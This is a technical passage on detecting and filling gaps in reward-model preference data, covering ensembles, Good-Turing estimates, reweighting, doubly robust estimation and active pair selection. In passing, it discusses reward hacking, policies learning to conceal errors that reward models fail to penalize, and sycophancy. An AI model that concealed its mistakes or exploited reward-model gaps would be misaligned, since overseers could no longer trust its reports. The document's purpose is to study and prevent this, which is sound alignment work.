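Measuring the distance to the nearest training response can miss gaps in a preference dataset. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of pairs in which both answers conceal an error. A new concealing answer would lie very close to the training data, but the reward model's weight on concealment would still be undetermined because the answers in each pair don't differ in that respect. For a reward model, it makes more sense to measure distances between differences. The developer would subtract the embedding of an honest answer from that of a concealing one and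 check whether any training pair has a similar difference.

### Disagreement between reward models

Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same dataset and see where their scores diverge. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation of the scores. The models may differ in their random starting weights, in which comparisons they are trained on, or both.

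In the concealment example, the three versions of the reward model agree on the honest answer but score the concealing one 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, a standard deviation of 0.3. This disagreement correctly identifies the gap in the dataset. If training had penalized large weights, the penalty would have pushed the undetermined weight to zero in all three models. They would all have scored the concealing answer 0.9, with no disagreement to reveal the gap, even though it would be the same size.

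*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes an ensemble design that penalizes each member for moving away from its own starting weights, so the members keep disagreeing unless the data bring them into agreement. But to save computing time, the members share one pretrained language model and differ only in small networks on top, so they can't disagree about anything the shared model fails to represent.

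*RewardUQ* uses the standard deviation to put an interval around each score and treats a comparison as uncertain if the two intervals overlap. With intervals of one standard deviation, the concealing answer's interval runs from 0.6 to 1.2, which includes the honest answer's score of 1.0, so this comparison would count as uncertain. The paper found that the size of the reward model and the choice of pretrained model affected the quality of the uncertainty estimates most. But it measured that quality on labeled pairs, so its results don't guarantee good intervals where labels are missing.

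Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that every member makes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part that all J members share and a part of its own. If these parts are independent, then

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1)/J

error variance of the average score = shared variance + own variance/J

| Shared variance | Own variance | Disagreement among five models | Error variance of their average |
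|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The models in the second row's ensemble disagree ten times as much as those in the first, but their average score has only a fifth of the error variance. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to identify the error all the models share from their scores alone. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if long answers were better. Finding the shared error takes an outside measure of quality, such as human judgment or an exact check of the answer. The noise in a single outside measure looks like an error that all the models share, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two measures with independent errors.

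It is unclear how well ensemble disagreement works in practice. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, likewise advises treating disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty rather than as a comprehensive test for anomalies.

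### When distance and disagreement conflict

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, measured distance and disagreement on the same policies. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three strengths of the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and had each version answer school math problems. They trained three smaller reward models on different resamples of UltraFeedback. As the penalty grew stronger, the responses' distance from the UltraFeedback centroid fell slightly, from about 0.175 to 0.163, but disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09.

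The researchers report perfect rank correlations of −1 between the penalty and distance and +1 between the penalty and disagreement. Each correlation rests on only three settings. Three numbers in random order consistently rise or fall a third of the time, so these correlations are weak evidence of a trend. The distance is also measured to the average UltraFeedback response, and a policy can get closer to that average without getting closer to any actual comparison.

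In their conclusion, Sahoo and colleagues blame the disagreement on responses leaving the reward models' training distribution, although they had measured the responses moving toward its center. They also conclude that a more cautious policy is easier for later training to corrupt. They measure this by subtracting true accuracy from the learned reward, after rescaling each by its starting value. The difference was negative for most of training, which means the learned reward usually hadn't grown more than true accuracy had. The study is better read as an example of two gauges giving opposite readings. It doesn't show which was right, because the researchers didn't compare either gauge with the reward models' errors on individual responses.

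### Estimating what a source has not yet produced

Distance and disagreement require a response to measure. Statisticians also have ways to estimate how much a sample has missed. One came out of codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing. Good published it in 1953, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next draw will be of a new type is

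number of types seen exactly once / number of draws

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 responses, sorts them into types of behavior, and finds 120 types that occur only once. An estimated 120/10,000, or 1.2%, of the source's probability then lies in types that haven't appeared yet.

Types seen once resemble types that the sample only just missed, so they can be used to estimate the total probability of unseen types. A type with probability p is absent from n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected unseen probability. The chance of seeing that type exactly once in n + 1 draws is (n + 1) × p(1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing this chance by n + 1 gives the type's contribution to the expected unseen probability, and this holds for every type, as *Forking* (2026) sets out. Using n draws instead of n + 1 makes almost no difference in a large sample.

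The guarantee for any single sample is much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound that holds for any set of types. With 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 5 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 0% to about 6%. Reducing the bound to 1 point would take around 257,000 draws. Typical errors are far smaller than the bound.

A bigger difficulty is that the estimate depends on how the developer defines a type. It approaches 100% if every distinct wording counts as a type, because nearly all 10,000 responses then occur once, and it falls to zero if the only types are "helpful" and "unhelpful". Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* when they estimated how many mathematical theorems language models know. They asked each model for theorems thousands of times, merged different names for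 the same result, and used a relative of the Good-Turing method to predict how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. GPT-4o had produced 702 of an estimated 1,189 theorems, or 59%. The share fell to 40% when they also counted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items.

Those figures count types, while the Good-Turing estimate gives their total probability. An unseen 1.2% could be about 120 behaviors with a probability of one in 10,000 each, or a million far rarer ones. For a preference dataset, it would also be better to sort pairs by how the two responses differ, since a type of response that is common but never paired with a different type provides no contrast.

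### Counting twice

Census offices use a different method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many people they missed. After the census, they conduct a separate survey of some areas and check how many of the people it finds were already in the census. If the two counts are independent, then

estimated population = census count × survey count / number of people in both

Suppose a census counts 900 people in a town and a survey finds 500, of whom 450 were in the census. The census therefore caught about 90% of residents. The estimated population is 900 × 500/450 = 1,000, so the census missed about 100 people.

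The main weakness, as Tam and Holmberg (2026) explain in *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods*, is that people who avoid the census may avoid the survey too. Suppose 100 of the town's 1,000 residents never answer anyone. If the census reaches 90% of the others and the survey reaches half, the counts are 810 and 450, with 405 in both. The estimate is then 900, which misses the 100 who never answer. In simulations with Australian census data, this kind of dependence severely biased some estimates of census accuracy for subgroups. Including each person's census nonresponse in the survey's response model removed about 90% of the bias. This was possible because the data recorded who hadn't responded, which is a good reason for a developer to keep records of filtered and skipped responses.

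The same calculation could apply to kinds of behavior. If random sampling finds 80 kinds of failure and a separate team of testers finds 50, 40 of which were also in the sample, the estimated total is 80 × 50/40 = 100. The two searches found 90 between them, so about 10 are missing. That is probably too low, because both searches tend to find conspicuous failures and miss subtle ones.

Both methods describe only the source the developer sampled, so they don't count a behavior as unseen if top-p sampling or a filter makes it impossible. An optimized policy is also a different source from the model that generated the candidates, so the original estimate doesn't show when training makes an unseen behavior common. The developer can repeat the estimate on samples from the policy during training, but by then the reward model has already influenced the policy.

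### Checking against an independent list

A developer can look for gaps in a preference dataset by listing behaviors that matter and checking whether the dataset covers them. The list has to come from another source, such as a written specification of how the model should act or records of past incidents. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a dataset of attacks on language models by paid crowdworkers. The researchers knew the dataset was incomplete because their own informal testing had found types of successful attack that it lacked. It also contained no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. The paper suggests giving testers a taxonomy of attacks to work through.

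For preference data, the audit would count contrasts, meaning pairs in which exactly one response shows the behavior. Movva and colleagues already have most of the method this requires. To compare datasets, they had a language model read 10,000 random pairs from each and judge which response showed a given feature more. They then dropped any feature that appeared in under 5% of a dataset's pairs. This is sensible for estimating preferences, but a coverage audit would need to keep those features.

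Suppose such an audit produced the following counts.

| Behavior and setting | Contrasts in 10,000 pairs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Admits a mistake in chat | 240 | Reasonable coverage |
| Refuses a dangerous request in chat | 900, with the refusal usually losing | Good coverage but bad labels |
| Refuses to make a dangerous tool call | 3 | Almost no coverage, or errors by the judge |
| Admits a mistake after running code | 0 | At most about 0.03% of pairs |

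The last figure comes from a standard rule that if an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A dataset of 100,000 pairs could still contain about 30 such contrasts. The judge's errors also limit what the audit can detect. A judge that wrongly reports a contrast in one pair per thousand would report about 10 false ones in a sample of 10,000, so someone should read the pairs when the counts are this low.

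The sustainability example shows why each entry needs a setting as well as a behavior. A dataset with many contrasts about honesty in chat may have none about honesty in a report on a long coding task. A reward model may still generalize from one to the other, so an empty row shows where to test the model but doesn't show that its scores there are wrong.

An audit like this finds only gaps that someone thought to list. A specification covers what its writers foresaw, and incident records cover what people noticed and reported. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Any list based on incidents would include sycophancy now, but it would still omit unexpected behaviors that nobody has observed.

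### What outsiders cannot check

Nearly all of these methods require the compared responses, which outsiders rarely have. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods its developer used to collect it. Vendors' default contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing the data. Without the compared responses, an outside researcher can't list their features, measure a policy's distance from them or count contrasts.

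If the reward model is public, researchers can still test it directly, for example by scoring every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer. This can reveal wrong scores, but usually not whether they come from missing comparisons, bad labels or the pretrained model.

A developer could let outsiders check some of this without releasing any text. For each behavior on a public list, it could publish the number of contrasts before and after filtering. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's judge, but they could see which behaviors had no contrasts.

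## Reweighting the comparisons that exist

If some comparisons are too rare, a developer can give each of them more weight. Survey researchers do this routinely. If young people make up 20% of a population but only 10% of a sample, each young respondent counts twice. Reweighting is cheap because it needs no new labels, but it limits the developer to what annotators have already said.

### The same ratio under three names

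Survey researchers, statisticians and machine learning researchers use different names for what is essentially one formula:

weight = share in the target population / share in the data

Post-stratification applies the formula to groups, such as age groups. Inverse propensity weighting applies it to nonresponse. Units that receive a label with probability ρ each get a weight of 1/ρ, because only a fraction ρ of them reach the dataset. In the earlier thumbs example, weights of 25 and 100 would turn the 24 positive and 4 negative ratings back into 600 and 400. Importance weighting applies the formula to probability distributions. If the current policy produces a response twice as often as the model that generated the dataset, that response gets a weight of 2. A comparison contains two responses, so its weight is the product of their two ratios.

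All these weights enter the reward model's training in the same way:

weighted loss = average of w × [−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))]

A comparison with a weight of 2 has the same effect on this loss as two copies of it.

The effect of reweighting depends on whether the reward model's input shows which group a comparison belongs to. Suppose older annotators prefer formal answers and younger ones prefer casual answers. The input includes the text but not the annotator's age, so the model learns an average of the two preferences, and the weights determine how much each group contributes. If coding prompts are rare in the dataset, the model can still identify them from the text. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it would learn the same scores with or without weights. Weights matter here mainly when the model is too limited to fit every kind of prompt accurately.

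### Overlap

The ratio is undefined when the share in the data is zero. Reweighting therefore requires overlap, the condition that everything in the target population had some chance of being compared and labeled. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) states a similar requirement for search engines. Its method weights each click by the inverse of the chance that a user looked at that position on the results page, and its estimates are unbiased if every position has a nonzero chance. Weighting can't correct for a result that nobody looks at, because that result gets no clicks.

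A reward model needs overlap in contrasts as well as in responses. In the concealment example, every pair contributed a slope of zero for the weight on concealment, and would still contribute zero if it were weighted 1,000 times as heavily.

Overlap can also hold in principle but fail in a particular dataset. A dataset of 10,000 pairs will almost certainly lack a one-in-a-million contrast, and reweighting it then does nothing for the missing behavior. If the dataset does include one such pair, that pair receives an enormous weight. The weighted loss is correct on average across all possible datasets, but it can be far off on the one the developer has.

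Reweighting can thus help when a contrast is underrepresented but not when it is missing, and very rare contrasts are close to missing. In the hypothetical audit, 3 of 10,000 pairs contrasted refusing a dangerous tool call with making it. Giving each of them a weight of about 333 would raise their share of the data to 10%, but the reward model would then depend heavily on three labels. If each label had a 20% chance of being wrong, at least two of the three would be wrong about 10% of the time.

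### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make estimates noisier, because a few labels determine more of the result. Survey researchers measure this with a formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons, and 100 of them come from a group that should count for half of the total. Each majority comparison gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each minority comparison gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,778 = 360. For an overall average, the weighted data are about as precise as 360 comparisons with equal weights.

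Whether weighting reduces the total error depends on how much the groups differ. If 70% of the minority but only 30% of the majority prefer brief answers, the unweighted estimate of the preference for brevity is 34%, when the correct figure is 50%. Weighting removes this 16-point bias but raises the standard error from about 1.5 points to 2.5. If the groups differed by only 2 points, the bias would be 0.8 points, and weighting would add more error than it removed.

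Many researchers cap large weights as a compromise. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (Ferreira and Goyeneche, 2026) describes how Uruguay's statistics office capped the initial weights at 2.5 for its 2023 census, which missed an estimated 10.3% of the population. The same cap in the example above would raise the effective sample size from 360 to 623, but the minority would count for a third of the data instead of half.

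Importance weighting loses precision because it reduces the effective sample size to roughly the number of comparisons divided by the coverage coefficient for pairs of responses. If the policy's coefficient C(π) is 10 for every prompt, the coefficient for pairs is 10 × 10 = 100, and 100,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 1,000. The further a policy moves from the data, the more it needs reweighting and the smaller the effective sample becomes.

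### Duplicating labels from underrepresented annotators

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts post-stratification to annotators. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, calculates a weight for each group of annotators, rescales and rounds the weights, and duplicates labels accordingly. Developers can use it with any training program, even one that doesn't accept weights.

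The researchers tested reweighting on simulated annotators. They started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labeled as offensive or not, and simulated a population split equally between two types of annotator. Type A was less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B was more likely by the same amount, which the researchers varied from 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative dataset had six labels of each type per tweet. They then deleted three type B labels from every tweet, leaving type B with a third of the labels instead of half. They weighted each type by its share of the population divided by its share of the remaining labels, which gave 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for type A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for type B. These weights rescale to 1 and 2, so they duplicated every remaining type B label.

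Language models trained on the unbalanced labels predicted probabilities further from the original annotators' rates, and the error grew as the two types became more different. Models trained on the duplicated labels did about as well as those trained on the representative dataset. But F1, a measure of how well a model predicts yes-or-no labels, was nearly the same for all the datasets. For hate speech, which was much rarer, duplication didn't clearly help across all tweets, although it looked more promising on tweets the original annotators disagreed on.

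Improving the probabilities alone could still matter for a reward model, because Bradley-Terry scores depend on how often people prefer a response, not just on which response wins. Suppose type A prefers a response 80% of the time and type B 40%. With equal numbers of each, the response wins 60% of the time, which implies a reward difference of 0.41. If type B provides only a third of the labels, the response wins 67% of the time and the difference rises to 0.69, so the unbalanced data exaggerate its lead. Eckman and colleagues didn't test preference comparisons, so this argument goes beyond what they showed.

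Duplicating labels adds no new opinions. By Kish's formula, the 12 labels per tweet after duplication have an effective sample size of eight, fewer than the nine original labels. In the simulation, the deleted type B labels are also guaranteed to resemble the remaining ones. In practice, the older people who join a labeling platform may differ from those who don't, and weighting by age would not correct for that.

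### Matching the current policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use importance weights to make old comparisons resemble the policy's current responses. They train an ordinary reward model, train the policy against it for a while, and then retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with the weights

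w = [π(preferred) × π(rejected)] / [μ(preferred) × μ(rejected)]

Here π is the current policy and μ is the model that generated the data. They prove that, with enough comparisons, this reweighting brings the reward model's loss on the current policy's responses as low as its architecture allows. Their bound on the remaining error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight doubles, the same guarantee requires about four times as many comparisons.

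In a small demonstration of the method, the policy picks points on a plane, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model has only four hidden units, too few to fit all the peaks. Retraining with the full weights made the reward model accurate around the policy's current position. After three rounds the policy was close to optimal, while standard training stalled.

They also tested the method on language models, with a gold reward model as the judge. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard reinforcement learning to 71.4% after two rounds and 73.6% after three. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. Gains on a chat task were smaller, about 3 or 4 points.

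However, the full method also replaces the reference in the KL penalty with the latest policy. This change seems to account for most of the gain, based on runs that tested each part separately with the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Same, with parts of the training state reset | 60.0% |
| Same, with a new KL reference | 67.5% |
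| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

The two-round method gained 9 points over standard training, and the new reference alone gained 7.9. The remaining 1.1 points could easily be chance, because each figure comes from a single random seed and results in the main experiment typically varied by about 3 points between seeds.

The weights in these experiments were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000,000 into 1.014. They tried larger exponents, up to 0.03, but found no clear trend. The language model results therefore support changing the KL reference periodically more than importance weighting.

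They had good reason to flatten the weights, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the policy makes each token in a pair 5% more likely than the original model did. If each response has 100 tokens, the pair's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. With 500 tokens each, it is about 10²¹, and this one pair would outweigh the rest of the dataset. Flattening prevents this, but it also removes most of the correction.

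The method also requires the probability that the original model assigned to each response. These probabilities are easy to get if the developer generated the data with its own model and kept a copy of that model. They are much harder to get for a dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference or PRISM, which drew on about 20 models, particularly if some of those models' probabilities aren't available. Weighted preference optimization, an earlier method that Ackermann and colleagues discuss, avoids the problem by using only the current policy's probabilities. They point out that this is correct only if the original source was equally likely to produce every response. In their tests, weighted preference optimization beat unweighted DPO in three of four summarization settings but did worse in both chat settings.

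### Weighting feedback by the chance that users gave it

In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply inverse propensity weights to feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes. A reply that users rarely react to gets a large weight when somebody does react. They treat mistaken feedback as a separate problem, because knowing how often users click doesn't show whether a particular click was an accident. They tested the method on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain deliberate ratings rather than logs of ordinary use.

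*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, by many of the same researchers, shows how propensity weighting can fail when users never give negative feedback. They simulated users who copied some of the replies they liked and did nothing otherwise, then trained reward models on this feedback. The weighting methods treated every uncopied reply as disliked. R² measures how well the resulting scores matched the original ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

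| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Basic doubly robust method | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM, the paper's method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse propensity weighting helped slightly on one dataset, made almost no difference on another and made results worse on HelpSteer. More elaborate weighting methods did better, but none matched ImplicitRM. The basic problem is that weighting can't correct false labels. A reply the user liked but didn't copy enters training as a dislike, and a weight only changes how much that label counts.

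ImplicitRM instead estimates the chance that the user liked an uncopied reply. Let q be the probability that the user likes the reply and t the probability that a user who likes it copies it. Then

probability that the user liked an uncopied reply = q(1 − t) / (1 − qt)

With q = 0.6 and t = 0.2, this is 0.48/0.88, or 55%, so the reply counts as slightly more liked than disliked. The method learns both q and t during training. When the researchers stopped it from learning t, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.31 to 0.22.

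The data directly show only how often users copy a reply, which is q × t. A copy rate of 12% fits q = 0.6 and t = 0.2 as well as it fits q = 0.2 and t = 0.6. Telling them apart requires a further assumption about how liking and copying vary between replies. The paper proves that its method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but estimating them correctly is the hardest part. Its good results come from simulated copying, and real users might not copy as the simulation assumes.

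Explicit ratings avoid the confusion between silence and dislike, but the developer still has to estimate propensities. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), which studies ratings of products such as films, describes two ways. One requires a separate sample in which ratings are missing completely at random. The other, logistic regression, needs no such sample but assumes that the recorded facts explain everything relevant about who rates what.

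For a chatbot, the second assumption would often fail, because ratings can be missing not at random. The regression then gives pleased and displeased users the same propensity, so the weights don't remove the bias. A wrong propensity can also add new bias. If users rate a certain kind of reply 2% of the time and the developer's estimate is 1%, each of those ratings counts twice as much as it should.

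### Weights that fade during training

Another objection is that even correct weights may stop affecting a large neural network as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network called dogs. After enough passes through the data, most of the weightings had no distinguishable effect. They found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognize whether two sentences had the same meaning.

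When a model is too simple to fit every training example, the examples' weights determine which errors it makes. A large network can fit them all, so it doesn't have to trade errors on some examples for errors on others. In a reward model, a pair's margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and the loss on the pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the pair's weight. If the pairs are nearly unrelated to one another, a pair with a weight of 256 ends up with a margin about log(256) = 5.5 points larger than a pair with a weight of 1. That difference matters when typical margins are 2 points, but much less when they are 50.

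In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect of weighting, because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. But the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, and they ask how to choose a penalty that gives the intended weighting.

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained mathematically why the effect of weighting fades when a network can separate its training data. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), follow-up research suggests that weights can still affect how well a network generalizes if training stops after a limited number of steps. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) analyzes a loss that falls more slowly as the margin grows. Under a simple version of that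 loss, a weight of 256 makes the margin about six times as large instead of adding a fixed 5.5 points, so its effect persists. However, the score differences of a reward model trained this way would no longer correspond to preference probabilities, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model.

The objection is weaker when annotators disagree about the same item. If a pair has two labels for response A and one for response B, no reward model can fit all three. The best margin is log(2) = 0.69 however long training lasts, and reweighting the labels changes that margin. Eckman and colleagues' simulation fits this case because each tweet had many labels. Most preference datasets have one final label per pair, so a large reward model could in principle fit them all. A developer who trains on the comparisons for one or two passes will probably stop well before that happens, but should still check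 that the weights changed the scores.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimators reduce the reliance on correct propensities by adding a second model, which predicts the missing outcomes. For N comparisons, of which annotators labeled only some,

estimate = (1/N) × [sum of predictions for all pairs + sum over labeled pairs of (label − prediction) / estimated propensity]

The first sum fills in every pair with a prediction. The second uses the labeled pairs to correct the predictions.

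Suppose people would prefer the first response in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and annotators label a random half. The outcome model wrongly predicts a 70% chance that the first response wins in every pair, so the first sum is 700. The 500 labeled pairs include 300 wins, 50 fewer than predicted. Dividing −50 by the correct propensity of 0.5 gives a second sum of −100. The two sums add to 600, so the estimate is 60%, which is correct. If instead the predictions are right and the propensities are wrong, the labels match the predictions on average, so the second sum is close to zero whatever the weights.

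If both models are wrong, the error is roughly the product of their errors. With the same bad predictions and an estimated propensity of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the correction is −83 and the estimate is 61.7%. Inverse propensity weighting alone would give 300/0.6 = 500 wins, or 50%. Combining two moderately wrong models can therefore give a much better estimate than using either alone, but this isn't guaranteed if both are badly wrong about the same pairs.

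Uruguay's census is an example of the method in practice. In Montevideo, the capital, the census missed about 18% of people in the poorest areas and 3% in the richest. Ferreira and Goyeneche report that the statistics office first estimated response rates for about 4,500 small areas, then adjusted the weights to match known totals by age, sex and region. The second step acts as the outcome model. In the weighted data, 5.5% of people live in informal settlements, compared with 4.5% in the official count that included administrative records. Ferreira and Goyeneche acknowledge that some bias may remain, since the method assumes that missing households resemble counted ones with the same recorded characteristics.

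Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to preference data in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Their method approaches the right answer as data accumulate if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. It uses the reference policy's probability for each response in place of the propensity. This could help a developer who has a good record of how the responses were generated but doubts the Bradley-Terry model.

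Having two models offers less protection when both are wrong for the same reason. This can happen when a hidden cause affects both whether users respond and what they prefer, since a developer would normally build both models from the same records. In the simulated copying data, the basic doubly robust method treated silence as dislike and did worse than no correction on two of the three datasets. Doubly robust estimators also need overlap. If a kind of behavior has no labeled comparisons, the correction term adds nothing, and the estimate is just the outcome model's prediction. If the outcome model was trained on the preference dataset, that prediction comes from its own unlearned region.

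## Collecting comparisons where they are missing

Where overlap fails, a developer has to collect new comparisons. The best way to do that depends on why the old ones are missing.

| Collection method | Gap it can close | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the current policy | Responses that training has made common | Good responses that the policy has stopped giving |
| Active selection from a pool | Contrasts that are rare in the pool | Contrasts that the pool lacks |
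| Constructed pairs and new prompts | Contrasts that somebody knows are missing | Behavior nobody has thought of |
| Adversarial search | Bad responses that the reward model overrates | Good responses that it underrates |
| Two-phase follow-up | Comparisons that people skipped | Responses nobody was shown |
| AI judges | Pairs that people are too expensive to label | Pairs that the judge gets wrong |

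### Sampling from the current policy

In iterative collection, the developer trains the policy for a while, samples new pairs from it, pays people to label them, and trains again on the larger dataset, so the frame moves with the policy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2023) reports that large developers have repeated this loop about once a week. For Llama 2, Meta started with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more.

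Xiong and colleagues analyze which policies should generate the two responses in each new pair. One response comes from the policy that looks best under the current reward estimate. If the starting dataset already covers the best policy fairly well, the other can come from the reference model. If it doesn't, the other should come from a policy chosen to differ where the data are least informative, provided the information gained justifies the extra KL divergence. They prove that this exploration needs no coverage from the starting dataset. The number of comparisons required grows as m²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of features and ε is the acceptable loss.

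The proof works because, with a linear reward, each comparison in a poorly covered direction makes later comparisons in that direction less uncertain. With 100 features and a standard choice of settings, the lemma used in the proof implies that at most about 2,300 pairs can have more than half the maximum initial uncertainty, however many pairs the developer collects.

A neural network has no exact formula for this uncertainty, so developers use substitutes. The second response might come from an earlier checkpoint, a different temperature, or the best of several samples. Picking the best of eight responses shifts the policy by a KL divergence of at most 1.2, so it explores only slightly beyond what the policy already does.

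In their main experiment, Xiong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO, using a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the comparisons. They trained one version on 77,000 comparisons collected in advance. For another, they started with 25,000 and collected 52,000 more over three rounds. The fixed-data version had a gold reward of 2.15 and the iterative version 2.67, and the gap was wider on prompts from a different source (1.71 against 2.46). The iterative version's average response length grew from 161 to 263 over the three rounds, which may explain some of its improvement between rounds. Length explains less of its advantage over the fixed-data version, whose responses averaged 241.

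A third version also generated new responses in several steps, but a reward model trained on existing comparisons labeled them, so it needed no new gold labels. It reached 2.59, which is 85% of the improvement. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on responses closer to those the policy is meant to give, regardless of where the labels come from. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues is better evidence about reward models because they retrained one on new comparisons in each round.

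Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, give a theoretical reason why the loop can build on itself. If the policy's shortfall is the distance between its KL-penalized reward and the best achievable, then

coverage coefficient of the best policy ≤ 1 + κ × shortfall / τ

This coefficient measures how well the current policy's responses cover those of the best policy. As the policy improves, its samples become a better source of comparisons. But κ grows quickly as the KL penalty weakens. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is about 9 at τ = 1 and about 485 million at τ = 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong.

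Iterative collection is better at finding bad behavior that the reward model overrates than good behavior that it underrates, because training makes overrated behavior more common in the next round and underrated behavior rarer. Suppose 5% of the reference model's responses admit a mistake, and the reward model scores them 2 points too low. At τ = 0.5, the optimal policy would admit a mistake only about 0.1% of the time. If both responses in each pair come from that policy, about 0.2% of pairs will compare a response that admits a mistake with one that doesn't. If one response comes from the reference model, about 5% will. Keeping an older model in the comparison is therefore an easy way to keep underrated behavior in the data.

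Neither source helps with a response that both models essentially never give. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in a simplified setting that a DPO step does nothing to a response that never appears in the data. In their experiments with a real language model, however, the probability of similar responses did change.

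### Choosing the most informative pairs

Active selection starts with a pool of unlabeled pairs and picks the ones whose labels should teach the reward model most. If the reward is linear in a response's features, the standard measure is the Fisher information:

information = sum over chosen pairs of p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

As before, d is the difference in features within a pair, and p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. A pair is informative if d is large and p is close to 0.5. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win but only 0.0475 when one wins 95% of the time, so for the same d, labeling the evenly matched pair gives about five times as much information.

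A D-optimal design chooses the pairs that maximize the determinant of the information matrix, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about the weights. Suppose a pool has 9,990 pairs that differ only in helpfulness and 10 that differ only in concealment, all equally uncertain, and the developer can afford 20 labels. The determinant is then proportional to the number of helpfulness pairs chosen times the number of concealment pairs chosen, so the best choice is 10 of each. A random draw of 20 would have about a 2% chance of including any concealment pairs.

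If the pool has no concealment pairs, the determinant is zero whichever pairs the developer chooses. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. Concealment then multiplies every selection's determinant by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which pairs the method picks.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply this design to neural reward models by treating the last layer's inputs as the features. They compared eight selection methods on two datasets, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training data had 40,000 prompts with 10 responses each. Every round drew 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and a gold reward model labeled between 125 and 1,000 of them. Over five random seeds, the D-optimal methods ranked new responses more accurately than the alternatives and varied less between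 runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining helped, as did comparing responses to different prompts. But the method depends on the features, so if the language model represents honest and concealing answers almost identically, d is close to zero and the design is unlikely to select those pairs.

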